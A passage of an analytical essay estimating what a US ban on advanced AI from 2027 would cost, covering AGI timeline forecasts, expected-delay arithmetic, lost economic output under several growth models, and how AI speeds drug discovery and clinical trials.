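Data from other companies suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam examined how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. He found that at OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI Futures Project's scenario or METR's trend would predict. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. His data include little or nothing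 from Anthropic, so they don't refute METR's estimate, but they weaken the inference from faster benchmark gains to AGI in 2027.

Some forecasters who take the acceleration seriously also stop short of the AI Futures Project's conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. METR's work makes an early date more likely, but not likely enough to assume.

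For the ban from 2027 to 2037, the forecasts give these delays in the fixed-date model.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median date | Delay at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April (Lifland) | Automated coder, which is not AGI | Mid-2030 | 6.5 years |
| AI Futures Project, April (Lifland) | AI that matches top experts | About mid-2033 | 3.5 years |
| Metaculus, July | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | 8.4 years |
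| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 | 4.2 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals | 2050, if before 2100 | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that matches top experts | Around the start of 2028 | About 9 years |

If the ban stopped all progress and nobody caught up afterwards, the delay would be ten years in every row. The dispute over METR's findings makes a large difference to the length of the delay, but only if research continues during a ban.

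### Why the median misleads

The zero for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is misleading. Someone who thinks AGI will most likely arrive after 2050 can still think it might arrive in 2032, in which case a ban would delay it by five years. The expected delay is the average of the delays for all possible arrival dates, weighted by the probability of each date.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI would have arrived during the ten-year ban, spread evenly over those years. If it would have arrived during the ban, the delay is five years on average. If it would have arrived later, the delay is zero. So

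expected delay = 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1 year.

The median could be 2060 or 2090 without changing this result. Very late dates can't offset early ones, because the delay never falls below zero.

The panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2050 (half of 80%). If that chance were spread evenly over the 24 years from the start of 2027, there would be about a 17% chance that AGI would otherwise have arrived during the ban, and the expected delay would be about ten months. Experts who expect progress to speed up would put less of the probability in the early years.

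The expected delay is much longer under the November forecast. If AGI would have arrived during 2027, a ban until 2037 would delay it by about nine and a half years. A 35% chance of arrival in 2027 adds 3.3 years to the expected delay, and a 65% chance adds 6.2 years, not counting arrivals between 2028 and 2036.

### A permanent ban

If the ban has no end date, E is infinite and so is the delay. The loss is then everything AGI would have provided from T onwards, though its discounted value can be finite. But a later legislature can repeal a ban intended to be permanent. If the chance of repeal is 5% a year, the ban lasts 20 years on average.

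In the fixed-date model, a ban causes no delay if it is repealed before anyone could have built AGI. If AGI would have arrived three years into the ban, the ban has an 86% chance of still being in force then. If it is, it lasts another 20 years on average, so the expected delay is 17 years. If AGI would have arrived 23 years into the ban, the chance falls to 31% and the expected delay to about six years. If the ban stops all research, the expected delay is 20 years in both cases.

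The chance of repeal would probably change over time. Voters who saw foreign patients benefit from AGI might demand repeal, while a serious accident abroad could make the ban more popular.

### If AGI has already arrived

If Brockman is right that Astra could qualify as AGI, T is September 2026 at the latest, so a ban that starts in 2027 would be too late to delay AGI, and the formulas would no longer apply to AGI itself. By the AI Futures Project's stricter definition, AGI has not arrived yet. METR's findings at Anthropic support that view, because the company's researchers still use its models mainly as assistants, not replacements.

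What people lose depends less on the label than on whether the law lets them keep using existing systems. If they can keep using Astra, they lose only the better systems that would have followed, and the same formulas apply to those, with a later T for each. If the law withdraws Astra, they lose its services for the whole ban.

A ban could also come too late to stop systems that don't exist yet. If the November forecast is right, a ban that Congress passed at the start of 2028 would have a 35% to 65% chance of coming after AGI on the stricter definition.

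### A ban in one country

If the United States stops and China doesn't, the world gets AGI when Chinese laboratories build it. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese laboratories were about seven months behind the leading American ones. If they progressed as fast as the American laboratories would have, an American ban would delay the world's first AGI by only about seven months.

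Chinese developers might not keep up that pace. The group estimates that China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese developers would no longer have new American models to learn from. If American laboratories would have reached AGI in three years, Chinese laboratories would have three years and seven months of progress to make. At half the American pace, this would take a little over seven years, which would delay AGI by more than four years. Chinese laboratories would go faster if American researchers and investors moved abroad.

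Other governments might also join the ban. Axios reported that Sanders wants his bill to direct the federal government to work with other countries to prevent superintelligence worldwide. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, uses game theory to study when two rival states would each choose to pause. In its model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states regard a catastrophe as bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If only the leading state does, it pauses and the other keeps going in the hope of overtaking it.

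Governments would have to choose whether to ban the systems without knowing if they were safe. A ban on harmless systems could therefore spread to other countries whose governments believed the systems were dangerous. The delay to the world's first AGI could then be anything from a few months to the full delay a worldwide ban would cause.

Americans might wait longer than the rest of the world. Because the Sanders–Casar bill also covers deployment, an American company could not lawfully run a Chinese AGI, though Americans could take an approved drug that the AGI had helped discover.

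## Economic output lost

A halt to new AI models would leave existing ones in use, and firms are still learning what to do with them. The halt would therefore forfeit only the extra output that better models would have produced.

Most economists who study AI have estimated its total contribution rather than this extra output. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asked how much people would lose for each year that developers stopped training frontier models, and reported having seen no great analysis of the question.

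### Existing models would keep spreading

In a forecast in ProMarket, an economics publication, AI adds about $1.5 trillion to US output within five years, roughly 5% of the total, and $2 trillion over the longer term. Adoption is fastest in its middle phase and slows as each industry approaches its automation ceiling, the point at which AI has taken over all the work it can. If the ceilings reflect what today's models can do, a ban on new models would preserve the full $2 trillion and lose only the output that better models would add by raising the ceilings. That loss would be small in the first year or two, because firms would need time to adopt the better models too.

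Existing AI might speed up growth by itself. Matthew Barnett, a critic of AI pauses, discussed this with a reader of his essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*. The reader predicted that growth would climb well above 5% a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because engineers would keep adapting it to robots, which the reader expected to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030. Barnett was confident that they wouldn't, with or without a pause. He added that limits on chips would slow robotics too, since robot makers generate much of their training data in simulations that need a lot of computing. Neither gave a calculation to support their prediction.

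A ban could also slow the spread of existing models. Guthmann imagines a halt under which teams could still fine-tune frontier models, using perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute each year. The Sanders–Casar pause would forbid any fine-tuning of models above its threshold, so firms that needed specialised versions would gain less from those models.

### Estimates for the years before AGI

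Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, produced a well-known low estimate in 2024. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. If AI affected 5% of tasks, weighted by their cost, and made them 13% cheaper, productivity would rise by

0.05 × 0.13 = 0.65%.

Acemoglu's own figures gave at most 0.66% over ten years. He was measuring total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. His estimate for GDP was higher, at 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

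Other economists questioned his inputs. Aghion and Bunel calculated a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's rate, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Anthropic, using data on what people do with its Claude models, estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. *AI Economics* (2026) attributes the gap between Anthropic's and Acemoglu's estimates to a single assumption about how much faster people work with AI. Both find that AI affects tasks worth 18% to 20% of wages, but laboratory experiments show people working 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while Anthropic's data imply 9 to 12 times. The higher figures probably overstate the average time saved, because people tend to use chatbots for tasks the chatbots do well, and checking the output may be slow. Acemoglu's figures are probably too low by now, because the experiments behind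 them tested older models.

Later projections mostly fall between these two. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on earlier technologies. It projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055, according to Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). OECD economists expect AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025).

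National statistics are still inconclusive. American total factor productivity grew by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, and *Economic Growth and the AI Revolution* finds no clear break attributable to AI. Firms may need more time to reorganise their work. But ProMarket finds that wages have lagged furthest behind productivity in the industries where AI can automate the most tasks.

Estimates like Acemoglu's are based on savings that workers achieved with tools already on sale, so a ban on new models would leave most of those gains intact. These estimates are a better guide to the cost of withdrawing existing chatbots, which the Sanders–Casar bill might require under a broad reading of its precursor traits.

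Comparing possible paths of AI progress gives a closer estimate of the cost of halting new systems. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model three paths to 2030 in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company with a stake in the answer. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. If a ban held AI to the modest path when it would otherwise have followed the extreme one, it would reduce annual growth by more than ten percentage points by 2030. If AI would have followed the modest path anyway, the ban would reduce growth by less than half a point.

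Suppose a better generation of models would permanently raise output by a small amount, such as 1%, and a ban postpones it by D years. The economy loses 1% of output in each of those years, or about D% of one year's output in total. A five-year delay would therefore cost about 5% of a year's output, or $1.5 trillion in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year. This estimate ignores growth, which would raise the loss, and discounting, which would lower it.

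GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. Someone who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot that costs $20 gets a surplus of $10. For a free chatbot, the surplus is the user's whole benefit. Under a ban on new models, people would keep the surplus from the chatbots they already use. But if this customer would have paid $45 for the next version, also priced at $20, his surplus would have risen to $25, so the ban costs him $15 a month. Because GDP counts only the price he pays, this loss can be added to lost GDP without double counting.

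### Cancelled data centers and lower share prices

A ban would also hurt the industry that builds AI. Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) assumes that spending on training would fall by 90% at first, though cheaper computing power would then lead people to run existing models more. It estimates interest rates in 2029 at about 7% with a pause and 11% without one. These are one investor's guesses, and they assume that without a pause growth would reach 30% a year by 2040.

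Only some of what investors lose is a loss to society. Suppose a company has spent $4 billion on a data center that would have cost $10 billion, and a ban leaves the unfinished building worth $1 billion as a warehouse. Society loses $3 billion. It doesn't lose the unspent $6 billion, because builders, steel and electricity can go to other projects, although some builders may be out of work for a while. Sanders's data center bill would cause more of this waste than a ban on training, because it would stop construction already underway and leave no new AI data centers to run existing models.

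A fall in share prices mixes transfers with real losses. If the rent for a cluster of AI chips drops from $5 million to $3 million, the owner loses $2 million and the drug company that rents it saves $2 million, so society as a whole loses nothing. Share prices also fall because AI companies lose the profits they would have earned from better models. Those profits are already part of the output lost to the ban, so adding the fall in share prices to the lost output counts them twice. A crash would do further harm if it bankrupted lenders or frightened households into spending less, because people with no connection to AI would then lose their jobs.

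Spending on AI gives some idea of what investors expect. A National Bureau of Economic Research paper co-written by Jonathan Wachter estimates that for the last dollar invested to break even, productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 in the near term. Investors may be badly wrong, as they have been about other technologies. Even if they are right, some of that rise would come from models that a ban would leave on the market.

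### How AGI could speed up growth

A factory owner who doubles his machines without hiring anyone gets much less than double the output, because nobody is there to run the extra machines. AGI could remove this limit. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the owner can double the workers along with the machines, and the economy can use part of its output to make more of both.

Suppose every $100 of machines and AI workers produces $60 of goods a year. If the economy invests a quarter of those goods, or $15, and $5 worth of equipment wears out, the stock of machines and AI workers grows by $10, or 10% a year. Output grows at the same rate as long as nothing else runs short.

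AI systems that do research could raise growth further. New ideas let people produce more with the same equipment, but ideas in many fields are getting harder to find. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, assumes that about 0.5% of people work in research and development. If AI could do the research, companies could multiply the number of researchers by making more chips. Their discoveries would raise output, and part of it would pay for more chips.

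*GATE* (2025), a computer model built by the research group Epoch AI, simulates much of this process. In the model, investment buys computing power. Developers use some of it to train models that can do more tasks and the rest to run those models as "digital workers", whose output pays for further investment. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that world output in GATE can grow by more than 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year, which economists call explosive, requires AI to do 50% to 70% of tasks.

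Potlogea and Ho then made the model more conservative by assuming that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how far automation will go, and that workers who lose their tasks to AI can't switch to other tasks. When AI could do 40% of tasks, growth still reached 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

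GATE does poorly where its results can be checked. Its default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely, and imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was worth $500 billion. Epoch AI points out that the model lets AI replace physical workers without robots. The model also assumes that any task can be automated with enough computing power. But the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), notes that the model omits AI's contribution to research in other fields, which could make growth even faster.

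According to the paper, users can also cap large training runs to imitate regulation, which makes GATE one of the few models that could simulate a pause directly. The resulting estimate of lost output would be only as believable as GATE's estimate of growth without the cap.

### Tasks that hold output back

Computing power has become vastly cheaper without making the economy grow faster. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who notes that a desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Offices still needed people to decide what to calculate and to persuade customers to buy the result.

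Jones calls the tasks that remain slow "weak links". The term fits the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because of a brittle rubber seal, however good its other parts were. With Christopher Tonetti, he works out how much output would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by

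(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is close to zero, extra work of one kind adds almost nothing to output unless the other kinds increase too. As σ approaches 1, unlimited work of one kind makes total output unlimited.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. They assume that work that could be done remotely at a computer makes up a third of GDP, so an unlimited amount of it would raise output by about 19% (1.5^0.43 ≈ 1.19). That is a surprisingly small gain from a machine that could do all of the world's office work for free, but a ban that delayed it by five years would still cost about 95% of one year's output, by the rule for small gains.

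The result depends heavily on σ. GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, which raises the gain in Jones and Tonetti's formula from 19% to 87%. GATE has a different structure, so 87% isn't its prediction, but the comparison shows how much of the disagreement could come from σ alone. According to the technical paper on GATE, economists have very little evidence for such settings.

The output lost also depends on whether machines eventually do every task. If they could do 95% of tasks in unlimited quantities and people had to do the other 5%, output would be about 3.6 times as high, according to Jones and Tonetti's formula. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Growth explodes only if machines take over those tasks too. Jones and Tonetti mention caring for a confused patient at night and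 rewiring an old building as work that people may continue to do for decades.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, automation continues much as it has since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Anyone who expects AGI to be only a faster version of past automation will expect a ban to cost little for decades.

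Their evidence is weaker than the precision of these figures suggests. They had no direct record of when machines took over each task, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to reconstruct one, a step they call "heroic". They also warn that their numbers may change, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) later quoted 13% growth by 2040 for their fastest case. The blog's own forecast is at least 30%, because its author expects automation sooner. According to a research survey in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found that growth could run away despite bottlenecks if automation advanced fast enough.

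Economists as a group lean towards Jones and Tonetti. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey of 69 leading economists conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario in which, by 2030, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected annual growth of only 3.5% in 2050, against 2.5% without assuming such progress. The American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 at the faster rate than at the slower one. To explain why they didn't expect faster growth, the economists pointed to the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity and to shortages of chips and power. They were far from certain, and their 80% range for growth in the scenario was 1% to 7%.

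### A direct comparison of tools and agents

Sytsma's model comes closer to representing a ban than the others do. It compares a future in which AI remains a set of tools that help people work with one in which AI agents can replace workers and researchers and copy themselves as computing power allows. The two economies are identical in 2025, and he ran the model 1,000 times with different settings, each time to 2045. On average, the economy grew by 2.0% a year with only tools and by 5.8% with agents. By 2045 the economy with agents was, on average, about 3.6 times as large as the other. A few runs with extreme growth raised these averages, and the median growth rate with agents was 4.6%. In about 2% of runs, agents were so inefficient or so short of computing power that the economy with only tools ended up larger.

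Automating only part of the research produced little of the gain. Economies where AI agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce grew only slightly faster than the economy with tools. Where agents made up at least 90%, growth was more than 25 percentage points higher by 2045. If that is right, a law that allowed AI assistants but banned autonomous researchers would give up most of the economic benefit of AGI.

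Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe, as the cost if safe also requires. He estimates that the economy with tools would give up the equivalent of 1.2 to 2.8 times America's 2025 GDP by 2045. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives most weight to the runs in which agents achieve little. If the gap in growth continued after 2045, the range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

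He also estimates the value of having self-copying agents a year earlier, which is close to the cost of a one-year delay. The median is 0.6 of a year's GDP at a discount rate of 8%, and the middle 90% of runs range from 0.2 to 3.8. This is probably too high, because the calculation moves the economy's whole path forward by a year, including growth that would have happened without agents. The same formula gives about 0.2 for an economy growing 2% a year without AI. Subtracting this leaves a median of roughly 0.4 of a year's GDP for each year of delay.

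Some of Sytsma's other assumptions also raise the estimate. His agents are perfect substitutes for people, so the model has no weak links of the kind that Jones and Tonetti describe. He also assumes that energy is unlimited and that workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into new ones.

### A five-year delay

Suppose AGI would raise growth from 3% to 10% a year, and a ban postpones it by five years. Let output be 100 when the ban begins. After five years it is 116 with the ban and 161 without it. The economy under the ban is therefore at

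(1.03 / 1.10)^5 ≈ 0.72

of the level it would have reached, or 28% below it. When the ban ends, both paths grow by 10% a year, so the gap stays at 28% while the faster growth lasts. In money, it keeps widening. It is 45 units in the fifth year and about 73 in the tenth.

Limits on land or energy, or tasks that only people can do, may eventually slow growth, and the delayed economy can then close the gap. In this example, it reaches each level of output about three and a half years late. The delay is shorter than the ban because the economy kept growing at 3% during the ban.

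Faster growth under the ban would also reduce the loss. If Barnett's reader is right that existing AI could lift growth to 5%, the loss would fall from 28% to 21%.

The models' estimates of the output lost to the same five-year delay differ widely. The table assumes that growth switches immediately to the faster rate, although in most of the models it rises gradually.

| Source of the growth rates | Growth without AGI | Growth with AGI | Shortfall after a five-year delay |
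|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid scenario | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Sytsma, average of all runs | 2.0% | 5.8% | 17% |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-like progress, 2040 | 2% | Nearly 10% | About 30% |
| GATE with added frictions, 40% of tasks | 3% | 12% | 34% |
| GATE with default settings, 2027 | 3% | 23% | 59% |

The bottom row deserves little weight, since Epoch AI's researchers don't believe the growth rate. The top row may understate the effect of AGI, because the economists' 2.5% already allows for a good deal of AI progress. In most of the credible cases, the loss is between 5% and 30% of output while the faster growth lasts. This range applies only if the ban delays AGI by five years.

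### Halting electricity in 1880

Barnett compares a pause on AI today with a pause on electricity in 1880. He argues that stopping electricity would have threatened progress in most other technologies, even though people could have called it just one among many. He thinks AI that can replace human labour will similarly come to drive nearly all growth.

American history gives him some support. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and electrification didn't visibly change the rate. But growth might have fallen without it. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the growth in TFP up to 2023 would have disappeared. With a lower elasticity, the figure is 57%. If AI is the next stage of automation, stopping it permanently could remove most future productivity growth.

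But their test is much harsher than most bans would be. It stops every kind of automation for 73 years, whereas a ban on advanced AI would allow new industrial robots and ordinary software. Firms could also keep giving existing models new tasks for years before they ran out of work those models can do.

The length of the halt matters even more. If half of America's growth from 1880 onwards had depended on electricity, a ten-year ban would have cut annual growth from 2% to 1% and left incomes about 9% lower in 1890. A permanent ban would have left Americans today with less than a quarter of their present income. This assumption overstates electricity's contribution in the early years, because electrification took about fifty years to transform the economy.

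In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) expects AI, like steam and electricity, to take a long time to have its full effect, partly because firms must reorganise their work. If so, a short pause would cost little at first. Barnett's comparison is a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a pause of a few years. It applies to such a pause only if AGI would have arrived during it and weak links would have held AGI back far less than they held back electricity.

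### Who would have received the income

Extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. Economists often assume that each doubling of income improves a person's life by the same amount, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 is worth as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. If AGI eventually multiplied incomes by ten, the first doubling would bring only 11% of the extra money but 30% of the benefit. Adding up lost dollars therefore exaggerates the harm of a delay, because most of those dollars would have gone to people already much richer than people are today.

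The 28% gap is still harmful, because under the same assumption losing 28% of one's income hurts a rich person as much as a poor one. The gap matters less as people grow richer only if the value of extra money falls faster than the assumption implies.

The gains might also go mainly to people who are already rich. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, a share last seen in 1939. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, owners of capital receive all income once machines can do every task. An extra $50,000 a year from AGI would do about twenty times as much good divided among ten households that each earn $50,000 as it would if it all went to one household that earns $1 million.

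Lost GDP could also understate the harm of a ban, because it doesn't measure who would have received the gains. If AGI made food, schooling and medical advice cheaper in poor countries, a small part of the total economic gain could account for much of the improvement in people's lives. Governments could also tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds, though the models don't predict whether they would.

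The value of better health depends less on income, since a person with a high salary still wants to avoid cancer. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's contribution to health could matter more for human well-being than its effect on growth.

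## How much advanced AI would speed up medicine

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop. AI can already help chemists design a molecule much faster, but doctors testing it against a lung disease still have to wait for the disease to progress before they know whether it works. How much a halt would set back medicine therefore depends on which steps better AI would shorten and how many more drugs it would help succeed in trials.

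### From a biological target to a prescription

Drug development usually begins with a target, such as a protein that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that blocks or alters the target. Researchers used AI for much of both steps in developing rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), which gradually scars the lungs and is eventually fatal. Software from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine identified a protein called TNIK, which nobody had linked to fibrosis before, and a second program generated molecules to block it.

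*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from the target to a molecule worth developing took roughly 18 months. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the company's average for this step as 13 months, compared with 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. Those figures imply that AI makes this step two to four times as fast, but they come from a company with a financial interest in its drugs.

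Researchers then test the molecule on cells and animals to see whether it works and whether it is poisonous. AI can predict some failures and suggest better experiments, but cells take days or weeks to grow and animal studies take months. Getting from a target to the first human trial often takes three to six years, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*, though Insilico did it in 30 months.

Human trials have three phases. In phase 1, doctors give the drug to typically 20 to 80 people to check that it is safe. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether it helps patients, and phase 3 checks the result in a larger group. Phase 1 usually takes several months, phase 2 up to two years and phase 3 one to four years, with gaps in between. Cancer drugs take longer, and *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases and less than a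 5% chance of passing them all. Across all diseases, about half of drugs pass phase 1 and about 40% of those pass phase 2, according to an essay by Michael Santoro in ProMarket. Of the drugs that enter trials, 5% to 10% reach the market.

AI could save some time during trials. *Revolutionizing clinical trials* lists recruiting patients, designing trials and monitoring safety among the tasks it could improve. AI could also speed up paperwork. Citing Anthropic's announcement, Buntz (2025) reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* that Novo Nordisk had used Claude to cut the preparation of clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Saving ten weeks in each of the three trial phases would bring a drug to patients about seven months sooner.

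Rentosertib's history suggests that more time could be saved. The last patient in its phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2, finished in August 2024, but the first phase 3 patient didn't receive a dose until September 2026. Each phase 3 patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but the lead investigator expects approval to come three to four years after the trial's start (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Better AI can't shorten the 52 weeks, but it might shorten the two-year gap and the time doctors spend recruiting patients and analysing results, although some of those months are spent raising money and satisfying regulators.

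A regulator then reviews the evidence, which is quick by comparison. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted an application to sell the psoriasis pill zasocitinib and set a target decision date in the first quarter of 2027, according to the pill's maker, Takeda. After approval, doctors have to prescribe the drug and somebody has to pay for it, and AI can do little to speed up either.

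### Speeding up part of the work

If a share p of the work goes k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

times faster. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law.

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four before trials and six in trials. If AI makes the early work ten times as fast, the four years shrink to 0.4 and the total falls to 6.4 years. Here p = 0.4 and k = 10, so development is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04) ≈ 1.56 times as fast. If AI makes the early work only three times as fast, which is closer to what Insilico reports, the total is 7.3 years. Even if AI did the early work instantly, the six years of trials would remain. If AI made the early work ten times as fast and also halved the length of the trials, the drug would take 3.4 years.

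The formula describes the progress of one drug and doesn't measure how many new drugs reach patients each year. If companies start trials of 100 drugs a year and a tenth of them succeed, patients get ten new drugs a year. Cutting the early work from 4 years to 0.4 would bring each drug to patients 3.6 years sooner, but they would still get ten a year after that. The yearly number would rise only if companies started trials of more drugs or a larger share of the drugs succeeded.

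### What a higher success rate would add

The table follows 100 drugs into trials. It assumes that 50% succeed in phase 1 and 40% of those succeed in phase 2, which are the historical rates, and that half of the drugs that enter phase 3 are eventually approved.

| | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rates | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Phase 1 success rises to 87% | 87 | 35 | 17 |
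| Phase 2 success rises to 80% | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Both improve | 87 | 70 | 35 |

An improvement in phase 2 is worth more than the table suggests. When more drugs pass phase 1, companies pay for more phase 2 trials, in which most of the extra drugs fail. A phase 1 trial costs about $4 million on average and a phase 2 trial about $13 million, according to ProMarket. Raising phase 1 success to 87% would save about $17 million per approved drug, while raising phase 2 success to 80% would save about $53 million. The ratio between these savings is more reliable than the amounts, because the average costs of all the trials add up to far less than the $2.6 billion that ProMarket gives as the full cost of bringing a drug to market.

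Patients also benefit when several companies work on the same disease. If five drugs enter trials and each has a 10% chance of approval, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. At 17% each, it rises to about 61%. The real chances are lower when all five drugs act on the same target, because they will probably all fail if that target doesn't affect the disease.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

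The figure of 87% comes from an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group. They found that 75 compounds from companies specialising in AI had entered trials since 2015. Twenty-one of the 24 with phase 1 results succeeded. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that four of the ten with phase 2 results succeeded. Jayatunga and colleagues estimated that AI could raise a drug's chance of reaching the market from 5–10% to 9–18%, assuming ordinary success rates in phase 3.

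These samples are so small that chance could have greatly affected the results. A standard 95% confidence interval for the phase 1 rate runs from 68% to 97%, so AI-discovered drugs probably do pass more than half the time, the historical rate. For phase 2, the interval runs from 12% to 74%, which is compatible with AI lowering the success rate, leaving it unchanged or nearly doubling it.

Even the phase 1 result may not be due to AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI companies have worked on well-understood diseases with familiar kinds of chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The analysis also used a broad definition of an AI-discovered drug, which included old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases, and old drugs have often already passed safety tests.

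Rentosertib is a better test because AI helped choose the target as well as the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's phase 2a trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety. Across the three dose groups, between 72% and 83% of patients had an adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo.

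The encouraging result was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 ml in the 17 on the placebo. The difference is about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a range from just below zero to almost 250 ml, so chance could explain it. Twelve weeks is also a short time to study a disease that progresses over years.

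The phase 3 trial should give a much clearer answer. It will enroll 320 patients, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* adds that they will attend 47 Chinese centres, where doctors will measure how much lung capacity they lose in a year. If approval comes three to four years after the trial began, it will come six to seven years after phase 2a started. AI shortened the early work on rentosertib, but on that schedule the drug's trials will have taken about as long as those in the worked example.

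Zasocitinib has got further. In two phase 3 trials, symptoms improved by at least 90% after 16 weeks in 61% and 52% of psoriasis patients who took it, compared with 5% and 4% on a placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). In another trial, it cleared the skin completely in more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a pill already on sale. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes zasocitinib as "designed with AI".

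ProMarket's essay nevertheless describes AI-designed drugs as only now reaching phase 3. The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI-designed, since chemists have used computers to design drugs for decades. The scientist Coveney, quoted in Scientific Computing World, considers it debatable whether AI discovered some of the drugs that companies credit to it. Zasocitinib shows that a drug designed with the help of AI can pass phase 3. But it blocks TYK2, the same protein that Sotyktu blocks, so its designers already had good reason to think this would help. Its success is evidence that AI can improve a molecule, but provides little evidence about whether AI can find the cause of a disease.

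Other programmes have done badly. Recursion dropped its leading drug, REC-994, after early signs of benefit did not hold up. Another company's DSP-1181 appeared safe but never got beyond phase 1, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* finds little independent evidence that AI raises the share of cancer drugs entering trials that are eventually approved.

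### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen group

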